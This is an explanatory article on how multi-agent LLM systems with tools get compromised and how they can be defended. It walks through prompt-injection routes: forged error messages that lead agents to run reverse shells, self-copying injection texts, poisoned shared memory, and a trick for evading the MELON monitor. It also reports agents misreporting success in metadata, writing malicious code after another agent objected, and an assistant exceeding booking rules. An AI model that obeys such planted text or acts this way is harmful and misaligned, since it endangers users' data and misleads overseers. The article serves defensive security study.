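# Preventing and recovering from compromise in multi-agent LLM systems with tools

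## What does it mean for a multi-agent system to be compromised?

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several language models, or several copies of one model, divide up a task and act on it. A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). On its own it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when a developer gives it standing instructions, its own context (the text that forms its current input) and tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a shell or a database. When the model writes a request to call a tool, ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

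Developers use several agents when a single agent would run out of context space or time. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent breaks a question into parts, starts subagents that search the web in parallel, each with a separate context, and assembles what they return. An agent that splits a task and decides which agent acts next is called an orchestrator. Anthropic reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

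Agents affect one another by sending messages and through shared state, which is the memory, files, plans and summaries that one agent writes and another later reads. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding product, describes a simple setup in which each agent's mailbox is a file on disk and the agents pick jobs from a common task list that stays on disk after the session ends.

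*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the status reports and error messages an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. An orchestrator that receives "could not open the file" will look for another way to open it. This makes the system robust to ordinary faults, but it also lets anyone who can forge an error message influence which agent runs next.

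### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Much of what agents read is untrusted data, meaning content that someone with no authority over the system may have written, such as emails, web pages, files and tool results. Prompt injection is text that someone places in such data so that a model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Security specialists call this form of the attack indirect because the applicant has no access to the system and has only written a document that it will read.

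The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older fault. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command, which let visitors insert commands of their own. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the visitor's text separate, so the database engine never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predict the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the data, train the model to prefer instructions from the right source, or scan for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it, and he doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

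He suggests treating the model instead as a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone less privileged induces to act on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language. The staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save those statistics, but the directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

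Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to name files there. A list of forbidden names would need a new entry whenever a sensitive file appeared. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, with no way to specify to the operating system which one applies to a given write. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A customer who wants output written to a file passes the compiler a capability for that file, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass. Much later, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks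 and related it to information flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input should not determine trusted results.

An agent that may send company mail can be misused in the same way as the compiler, but it is more vulnerable. The compiler received the file name as a separate item, so its programmer knew which part of the input came from the customer. A model's context doesn't enforce that boundary, which is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". In a multi-agent system, the attacker's request can also pass through other agents. Triedman and colleagues describe subagents as in effect laundering the request, so that it reaches the agent with the dangerous tool as the output of a trusted agent.

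The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies also describe this pattern in their May 2026 joint guidance on agentic AI. In one scenario, a firm gives a procurement agent wide access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments in the agent's name, and the audit logs look legitimate.

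### An office assistant with five agents

Suppose a company runs an office assistant built from the following agents.

| Agent | Job | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Splits the user's request and decides which agent acts next | Messages to and from the other four; shared memory |
| Reader | Opens email and web pages and reports what they contain | The inbox and the web |
| Note keeper | Writes shared memory | The notes that all five agents read |
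| Coder | Runs code | Company files, including the customer list, and the network |
| Mailer | Sends email | Company files, as attachments, and any email address |

The hostile input is one incoming email, and the harm is the customer list leaving the company. The attacker who sent the email cannot run code on the company's machines or send mail in its name, but the coder agent can run code there and the mailer agent can send mail. A privileged action is a tool call that uses authority the attacker lacks.

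An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, says the quarterly reconciliation is waiting for the current customer list and gives an address to send it to. The reader agent reports this as an open task. The orchestrator, whose job is to complete open tasks, passes it to the mailer agent, which attaches the list. Each step would look mostly harmless if examined on its own.

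*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and uses this kind of route as its unit of analysis. It defines an attack path as an entry point, one or more crossings through which influence passes, and a resulting security failure. The attacker may control outside content, act as a user, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the memory store. Influence can cross when the system admits outside content, when one agent messages another, when an agent writes state that another reads, when someone's authority turns into an action, and when several agents make a joint decision. The supplier's email enters as outside content, crosses by message, and leads to a privileged action. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorization failure, in which an instruction gains, through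 a series of handoffs, authority that its author never had.

The same email can cause the same harm by other routes. The orchestrator might give the job to the coder, which uploads the file. Or the note keeper might record that this supplier receives the customer list every quarter, and the assistant might act on the note three months later, after someone has deleted the email. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes this last kind of route, in which untrusted content enters an agent's long-term memory, outlasts the session in which it arrived, and influences which actions the agent later chooses. The reader can also leak the list without sending an email or running code, because opening a web page sends the page's address to a server. If the customer list is in the notes, the reader could leak the names by opening an address that contains them.

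Yang and colleagues do not accept a failure in a multi-agent system as proof that interaction between the agents caused it, because a single agent with an inbox and permission to send mail could also leak the customer list. Interaction may leave a weakness unchanged, make it more likely or more damaging, or create one that no agent has alone. In the office assistant, the leak requires both agents, because the reader cannot access the customer list and the mailer never opens the stranger's email.

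### Compromise without harm, and harm without compromise

A system is compromised when an attacker's text influences what it does, against the intent of its user or operator. Compromise begins before any harm occurs and may not lead to harm. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) measures compromise and harm separately in a pipeline with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. Its Judgment Bypass Rate measures compromise at the attacked agent, regardless of what happens later at the executor. Without defences, poisoned shared memory led to execution in every trial. With an authorization check in front of the executor, the pipeline could contain the attack even when an agent's judgment had failed. In that case, a study would miss the compromised agent if it counted only executed actions, and would overstate the damage if it counted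 only misled agents.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it, so the gym still had to correct the problem. The report mentions no planted text, so this was misbehaviour rather than compromise.

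### Five questions for a defence

Yang and colleagues compare defences by which path each one targets, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it must trust, and what recovery remains if it fails. In the office assistant, for example, the company's mail server might refuse any attachment that the mailer sends to an address outside the company's address book. This is mediation, in which every action of a given kind must pass through a check outside the model that can refuse it.

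The rule targets routes that end in an email. It has access to the recipient and the attachment, but not to the mailer's reason for sending the message. It acts before the message leaves, which is the right time because a sent message can't be recalled. It depends on the address book being trustworthy and on no agent being able to add a contact. If the rule fails, it provides no way to recover. Yang and colleagues write that "local protection does not imply path closure", and here the rule does not stop the coder's upload, which never goes through the mail server.

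A step that looks like a check may not deserve trust. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it starts, but Anthropic explains that the request is approved as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. The protection comes from the normal permission prompts, which still apply to the teammate's edits and commands.

### Prevention, detection, containment, recovery

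Prevention keeps the harmful action from happening. For example, the company could keep the mailer and the coder out of any task that involves a stranger's email. This follows a rule of thumb that David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

Detection means noticing a compromise. A monitor might raise an alarm because the mailer is about to send the customer list to an address the company first heard from that morning. A person or program still has to act on the alarm to stop the email.

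Containment stops the compromise from spreading. An operator suspends the mailer and the coder and blocks new writes to shared memory. This does not remove the false note about the supplier already stored there or recall messages already sent.

Recovery removes the effects of the compromise and checks that the protected property holds again. The operator uses provenance, a record of the sources behind each piece of data, to find every note derived from the hostile email. The operator then deletes those notes or restores the memory to its state before the email arrived (a rollback), withdraws any permissions the assistant has granted since, and tests whether the same request still exposes the list. A rollback cannot retrieve a list that has already been sent out. In that case, the company can only take compensating actions, which are new steps that offset one it cannot undo, such as warning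 the affected customers.

ASD and its partners tell organisations to prepare and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. Yang and colleagues found that the works they reviewed evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment, although stopping an attack does not restore a system once its effects have reached memory, credentials or newly created agents.

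### What closing every path would mean

Path closure is the property that no route from a given entry point to a given harmful effect remains open. Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as points and the connections between them as arrows. To state closure, the graph also needs points for the shared memory, the tools and the outside world, and an arrow wherever content at one point can affect what happens at the next. Let $P(e,h)$ be the set of all routes from an entry point $e$ to a harmful effect $h$. The pair is closed if

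$$\forall p \in P(e,h)\;\; \exists c \in p : c \text{ stops the attacker's influence, whatever the text says.}$$

For the office assistant, $e$ is the incoming email and $h$ is the customer list leaving the company. Reliable checks on the mailer's messages, the coder's network traffic and the reader's web requests would block the routes described so far, even if the reader treated everything in the email as true.

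Saying that this pair is closed is a much smaller claim than saying the assistant is safe. Safety would require closing every pair of entry and effect, including those nobody thought to write down. Even with this pair closed, a hostile email could still produce a false summary that an employee acts on. The claim also doesn't cover a doctored spreadsheet, which is a different entry point, or an attacker who controls the memory store, who is a different adversary. The claim is reliable only if the graph includes every route. If the false summary persuades the employee to send the list himself, the attack has a route through him, and a graph that omits him would wrongly show the pair as closed.

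A company can easily close a stated pair if it is willing to give up the work. If it removes the mailer and the web and cuts the coder off from the network, very little can leave. People disagree about whether designers can close the pair while the assistant keeps reading and answering strangers' mail, and whether they can know that they have found every route. David C's pessimism does not settle this, because it concerns what a model will do with hostile text. He himself advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Someone can agree with him that no model will ever reliably refuse injected instructions and still think that the customer list can be kept from leaving.

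## How does hostile text reach a privileged tool?

In the office assistant, hostile text has to travel from the reader, which opens the supplier's email, to the coder or the mailer. The attacker can get the reader to pass on a malicious request as its own report, write text that each agent copies into its next message, or leave a note in shared memory for another agent to find. In each case, the request gains authority when a more privileged agent acts on it.

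### A false error message

Triedman and colleagues introduced control-flow hijacking in March 2025. The attacker forges one of the status reports that steer the orchestrator, which changes the control flow, or the order in which agents act.

In their simplest example, a user asks the system to show what is in a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file opens normally, but it contains a fake security error stating that the only way to view the contents is to run the file as a program. The file-reading agent reports this error as the result of its attempt. The orchestrator treats it as an ordinary fault and tells the code-executing agent to run the file. The rest of the file is the attacker's program, which in most of the tests was a reverse shell. A reverse shell connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it.

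The file-reading agent broke no rule, since it only read a file and reported what it found, but its report laundered the attacker's advice.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with mostly default settings. On AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: Magentic-One, an orchestrator that keeps a ledger of the task; Selector, which works without the ledger; and a fixed rotation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024, but Crew AI ran only with the OpenAI models. They varied the wording of the false error and of the user's request, ran each combination ten times, and counted a run as a success if the system executed the attacker's code. In the main test, the system visited a web page that directed it to download a second file.

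| System | Malicious web page, average | Malicious web page, most vulnerable model | Malicious local file, average | Older injection texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 98% | 70% | not given |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 58% | 100% | 77% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 62% | 58% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 90% | 3% | 0% |

The paper reports average rates of 45 to 64% for the web page, but simple means of its per-model rates run from about 49 to 77%, so the published range is only a rough guide. Results varied widely by model. MetaGPT ran the attacker's code in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and in 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. On AutoGen, the attack succeeded less often when one page held both the message and the program (19 to 22%) or when the page was only a screenshot (27 to 36%).

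Injection texts from earlier research almost never worked on these systems. Direct requests from a user also rarely worked with OpenAI's models. When asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never ran one, while GPT-4o-mini refused in 86% and ran one in 6%. The two Gemini models never refused and complied in about 40% of runs.

Some hijacks succeeded even though an agent had objected. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment advising against running it, and the code executor ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but it reported success in the metadata. The orchestrator acted on that report and told the coding agent to run the program.

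Tests on newer models have produced lower rates. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) uses the MultiAgentDojo benchmark, with 949 injected tasks for each model and configuration. Without any special defence, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average across the models, and never against GPT-5.5. The paper warns against treating that zero as general robustness, because stronger attacks adapted to the target might still work. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31.2% success rate for 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system without added defences. Neither test repeats the 2025 experiment, and Yang and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" counts different events in different benchmarks, so the drop from about half to 12.9% can't show how much models have improved.

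### Text that copies itself

A relayed request reaches the dangerous tool only if every agent on the way passes on the relevant part. An agent that summarises a document may well leave that part out. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack that prevents this by telling each agent to reproduce the whole hostile text in its output.

The text also contains separate jobs for agents with different tools and a running note that each agent can add to. In a data theft example, a web-reading agent reads the text in a document and repeats it. A database agent copies private records into the note and passes everything on. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. If the attacker instead wants to show the user a malicious link, the last agent leaves out the copying instruction, so the user sees the link without the text that produced it.

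Lee and Tiwari simulated multi-agent systems with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 360 pairings of user requests with attack texts for scams, malware and manipulated content. They compared a version that told each agent to copy the text to the next with a control that only told the first agent to pass an instruction to the second. When all agents could see the full message history, the copying version had a 13.92% higher success rate than the control with GPT-4o and was 209% more effective with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history from those before them, the copying version's success rate fell by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to repeat the text stopped it from spreading. The control rarely got beyond two agents in this setting.

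Copying made the attack less effective in one case, data theft among more than three agents with a shared history, where the control did better by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari suggest that agents found a complicated task harder when they also had to reproduce a long text exactly.

They also found that the stronger model was in some ways more dangerous, because GPT-4o, once compromised, followed the attacker's instructions more precisely than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the copying attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9%. The weaker model more often tried to follow the hostile text but made mistakes. Triedman and colleagues found a similar pattern on Crew AI, where data theft succeeded in 18 to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and in 3 to 42% with GPT-4o-mini.

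In a second experiment, 10 to 50 agents playing townspeople talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. Each agent recalled its three highest-scoring memories, based on relevance, recency and an importance rating assigned by the model. When the hostile text also manipulated the importance rating, it reached all agents in the ten-agent town within about five rounds. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, because an agent that heard the text could repeat it only if it later recalled it.

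These results are from 2024. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports that attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents mostly failed. One agent gave the secret away, but the two others did not repeat it. The samples are very small, but they show that text does not always spread between agents that can talk to each other.

### Notes that wait

With shared memory, hostile text read during one request can cause harm during a later one. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations from the security company Trail of Bits, includes an example built with Google's Agent Development Kit. A web-surfing agent that can save user preferences visits a page whose text is written as a preference. The text asks that any code found on a website go straight to the code-executing agent, without confirmation from the user, and the web-surfing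 agent saves it. Later the user asks about a different page, which contains code, and the web-surfing agent hands the code over for execution. The user has made two ordinary requests and has no reason to connect them.

In the same company, a loop between agents can extend the attack. The code-executing agent can create web pages, and the web-surfing agent can visit them. The first hostile page contains a program that the code-executing agent runs. The program publishes a second page on the user's machine, and a comment in the code sends the web-surfing agent there. That page installs the false preference, which then applies to every later page. A designer who labelled only outside websites as untrusted would miss the second page, because the system itself produced it.

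In another demonstration, the false preference leads to a data leak. The web-surfing agent opens a page of medical records, which adds the records to its context, and then opens a page with unfinished code. It completes the code using the records and sends the result to the code executor, which transmits the records to the attacker.

Hostile text can also enter with the user's own request. In one of the systems, a second model checks content from the web. An attacker can get around this check by putting the instruction in a link, after the "#" that normally marks a place on a page. When the user pastes the link, the instruction arrives as part of the user's message, so the second model never checks it. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for its demonstrations, so they show that these routes exist but not how often they would work.

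### Two robots and one model

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested whether an attack on one robot spreads to its teammates. Their system, LLaMAR, controls robots in a simulated kitchen, where the usual task was to put food in the fridge. They added a false notice to one robot's observations, giving it a reason to break a mug and an egg. All 252 runs used GPT-4o-mini, and many involved just one robot. The multi-robot conditions had five runs each.

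| Robot that received the notice | How the system chose actions | Runs in which a teammate acted for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, first of two | One model call for both robots | 5 of 5; 3 of 5 when repeated |
| Bob, second of two | One model call for both robots | 0 of 5 |
| Alice, first of three | One model call for all three | 3 of 5 for Bob, 3 of 5 for Charlie |
| Charlie, last of three | One model call for all three | 0 of 5 |
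| Alice, first of two | A separate call for each robot | 0 of 5; 1 of 5 with a more elaborate notice |

The study's most striking figure, that teammates acted for the attacker in up to 100% of runs, comes from five runs, and the repeat gave 60%. More importantly, one model controlled all the robots in those runs. It received every robot's observations in a single input and wrote an action for each, so the robots were not separate agents with their own contexts. Bob's camera did not show the hostile notice, but the model that controlled him had read it in Alice's observations. The model often had Bob break things while Alice carried on with the food, so a monitor watching the robots' behaviour would have flagged Bob instead of Alice.

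Nagaraja and colleagues argue that the spread is one-way because, when Bob receives the notice, the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches the hostile text. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the system, in which the model receives all the observations before it writes any action. The position of the text may still matter for some other reason.

The runs with separate calls are closer to a true multi-agent system. Alice still followed the notice, but Bob kept to the original instruction about the food, even though the shared planner had put breaking the mug on his list of subtasks in three of five runs. The researchers then tried 12 other notices. The only one that worked on Bob presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food he was moving. Alice's model wrote this claim into the shared memory in all five runs, and in four of them Bob's stated reasons began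 to mention contamination while he continued his normal work. In one run he finished with the food and then broke the egg.

### How acceptable steps combine

Control-flow hijacking takes the same kind of route as the supplier's email, sometimes also passing through a stored plan that a later step picks up. Yang and colleagues explain why a check at each boundary could reasonably approve it. The system is allowed to read the content, the intermediate task looks sensible, and the agent that gives the final order is entitled to give it. The violation shows only when someone traces the instruction to its source and compares the source's authority with the authority the action requires.

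In the office assistant, the mailer could verify that an order came from the orchestrator, and the malicious order would pass this check. To catch the attack, the mailer would need a record that the recipient's address came from a stranger's email. The reader dropped that information when it turned the email into an open task, which can happen even when a summary reports the content accurately.

Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of messages, and no single message contains a hostile instruction for a check to find. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) splits an attack into two fragments and tests the system with neither, each alone, and both, to show whether the attack needs the combination or one fragment is enough. Yang and colleagues describe research in which every report an agent gives is true but the selection of reports leads the group to a false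 conclusion, so checking them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Longer chains are possible in principle. Hostile text could enter through a document, persist in memory, sway a vote among agents and then trigger a payment. Yang and colleagues link failures into a chain of this kind, but they call it a synthesis across papers because no single study demonstrates the full sequence.

### Do several agents make an attack worse?

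To find out whether interaction between agents contributed to a failure, a researcher has to run the same attack on a single agent with the same tools. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations where this comparison would make sense, but only six included it. The other 15 show that attacks work on multi-agent systems, but not whether having several agents contributed. Some properties, such as whether agents collude, have no single-agent version. To study these, a researcher can keep the agents and change the relation between them, for instance by cutting a communication link. Of 36 evaluations of this type, 12 did something similar.

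The 2025 hijacking experiment has no single-agent control. Triedman and colleagues compare their false error message with older attack texts on the same systems, which shows that the message was much more effective than those texts. A single agent with a file reader and a shell might be fooled by the same message. They mention a 2024 demonstration by Jonathan Walker that used similar inputs against Anthropic's Computer Use, a single agent. The runs in which one agent objected and another went ahead suggest that interaction matters, but a single agent can also override its own objection. In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator decided that running the file might be unsafe, tried a dummy file it had made, noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, and then ran the attacker's program.

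In the robot study, a robot working alone broke 7 of the 10 target objects over five runs. With the same task and the same kind of notice, two robots controlled by one model call broke 8 when only Alice received the notice and 10 when both did. With separate calls and only Alice attacked, they broke 5. These differences could easily be chance. Nagaraja and colleagues also report that the system completed both its proper task and the attacker's in 43.3% of multi-robot runs with an injection, against 12.5% of the initial single-robot runs. But the single-robot runs included weaker wordings and a harder goal for the attacker, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of adding robots.

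There are good reasons why dividing the work could make a system safer. An agent that reads strangers' email and has a shell can go wrong in one step. If the reader has no shell, the instruction has to survive every handoff on its way to the coder. Let $p_i$ be the chance that step $i$ carries the instruction forward, given that it got that far. Then

$$P(\text{route works}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k .$$

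Suppose, for illustration, that each step of an attack succeeds 80% of the time. An attack on a single agent then succeeds 80% of the time, while an attack along a three-step route succeeds only 51% of the time. But a larger system usually has more than one route. If three such routes operated independently, at least one would work in 88% of attacks, so dividing the work among agents would make the system slightly more vulnerable than a single agent. In practice, the routes are unlikely to be independent, because several agents often use the same model and the same text may compromise each of them.

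Retries also help the attacker. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, one prompt failed in all five attempts against a root agent that coordinated several subagents. Repeating the prompt up to 15 times succeeded in three of five attempts. An orchestrator that keeps looking for another way to finish a task may make these retries itself.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* offers the clearest evidence that handoffs between agents create a weakness that a single agent doesn't have. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL, a defence that tracks untrusted data outside the model, cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about two of the 949 tasks per model. According to the paper, every attack that still succeeded passed data from one agent to another in a way that lost the record of its origin. The remaining rate is small, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew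 about the gap would target it.

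## Can models and filters reject every injected instruction?

If every agent in the office assistant treated the supplier's email purely as information, the customer list would stay in the company no matter which tools the agents had. Developers try to get agents to do this by training the model, marking untrusted text in the prompt, and running a filter alongside the model.

Developers train a model to resist injection by planting instructions in the data it reads and rewarding it for ignoring them and doing the user's task. Broader versions teach the model to put the developer's standing instructions first and the user's second, and to give text in tool results no authority. OpenAI automated the creation of training examples for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. It trained a language model to write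 injections, try them in a simulator, and revise them based on the agent's responses. One of the resulting emails made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office message. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that still worked.

Marking changes the prompt but not the model. Spotlighting uses special delimiter tokens to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the genuine instruction last.

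A filter is usually a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It checks tool results before the agent reads them, or the agent's output before it takes effect, and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. A stricter filter blocks more attacks, but also more messages from real suppliers.

### Why databases have a fix

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the database a command with a gap where the name will go. The database parses this command, which fixes the operations it will perform, and then receives the name. It can compare the name with those in its table but cannot read it as a command. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, SQL injection was a problem of structure, and getting better at recognising malicious queries did not solve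 it.

A language model has no stage at which the permitted operations become fixed. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's computation as $F(p\,\|\,d)$, where the prompt $p$ and the data $d$ are joined into one string. Delimiters don't fix the permitted operations either, because the model has only learned how to respond to them and an attacker may be able to type them too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as good practice but not as a hard security boundary.

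Because of this difference, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a fix. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he doesn't prove that every possible model must fail.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, do claim a proof. They consider a model that receives trusted instructions $s$ followed by untrusted text $u$, and they require that

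$$u \equiv u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u) = \Pi\,Y(s\,\|\,u').$$

Here $Y$ is the model's probability distribution over actions, and $\Pi$ keeps only the decisions that carry authority, such as refusing, calling a tool or writing to memory. The symbol $\equiv$ means two texts have the same meaning for the task. In the office assistant, encoding the supplier's email differently, or adding meaningless characters to it, should not change which tools the agents call.

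Their argument starts from the fact that instructions and data share a vocabulary. The model turns the word "send" into the same initial vector whoever wrote it. A detector that tries to infer the source from such vectors therefore has a minimum error rate of

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr),$$

if both sources are equally common. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the vectors from the two sources have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text must feed into the model's decisions, since a model that ignored the email could not summarise it. Finally, any message has an unlimited number of variants with the same meaning, and training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on those therefore doesn't guarantee correct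 behaviour on the rest.

They conclude that perfect prevention inside such a model is mathematically impossible, but their argument shows only that finite training can't certify the model's behaviour on every variant. It doesn't show that some variant must succeed. A model that never called a tool, never wrote to memory and refused every request would be useless, but it would make the same decisions for all variants and so meet the requirement that, according to the theorem, no such model can meet. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would also meet the requirement, so meeting it is not the same as resisting injection.

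The detector's error rate also applies most clearly to isolated words. Deeper in the network, vectors reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions overlap there. They measured the difference between instructions and user text inside Llama 3.1 8B using the maximum mean discrepancy, which cannot establish overlap. When they tried five injection techniques on that model and Mistral 7B, both models refused every harmful request.

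The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models with a source tag that no text can forge, or systems where software outside the model authorises tool calls. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer, as an early example of the separation they want. A reliable tag would let the model recognise where text came from, but the model would still have to learn to act on that information.

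The remaining part of the proof still matters for path closure, because nobody can certify that an ordinary model will work as a check on every possible text just by training and testing it on examples.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and revises it until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

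All their automated attacks repeatedly propose some texts, score the results, and use the promising ones to write the next batch. One version follows gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third uses a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

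| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiter tokens in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
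| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the method |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. The other defences target prompt injection. The tests differ too much to rank the defences by their rates.

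Attackers who knew how MELON works evaded it. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the tool results, and flags an injection if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. The attackers added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the injected instruction. The malicious call then appeared only in the real run, so MELON did not flag it.

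Many successful injections looked like routine office messages. One that passed Protect AI's classifier claimed that company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. Nasr and colleagues note that a detector can't flag such texts without also flagging many more harmless ones. The supplier's request for a customer list poses the same difficulty, because some suppliers have a legitimate reason to ask for data.

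### Why static tests mislead

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of one benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Developers can train against such a list, directly or through similar examples, and the model may learn the style of those attacks without learning to ignore instructions in data. A real attacker will use whatever text works, which may look nothing like the examples.

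This objection applies to a test by Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how the team attacked a multi-agent energy management demo on Amazon Bedrock through its chat window. The researchers told the supervisor agent to forward their text to another agent without paraphrasing it, and that agent filed a fraudulent refund ticket. Amazon's built-in filter was off at the time, and it stopped every attack once Unit 42 switched it on. Operators should switch the filter on, but the result doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the message to get past it.

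An attacker's persistence can also change which model looks safest. Cisco tested 15 commercial models against direct attacks by users, a different threat from planted text. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-message rate but the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%.

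The attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had advantages that a stranger writing to the office assistant would lack. They had ample computing power, and in the classifier tests their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The rates measure success after a long search, so a 95% rate doesn't mean that 95 of the next 100 hostile emails would work. Even so, the rates show that a company shouldn't rely on any of these defences to close off an attack path.

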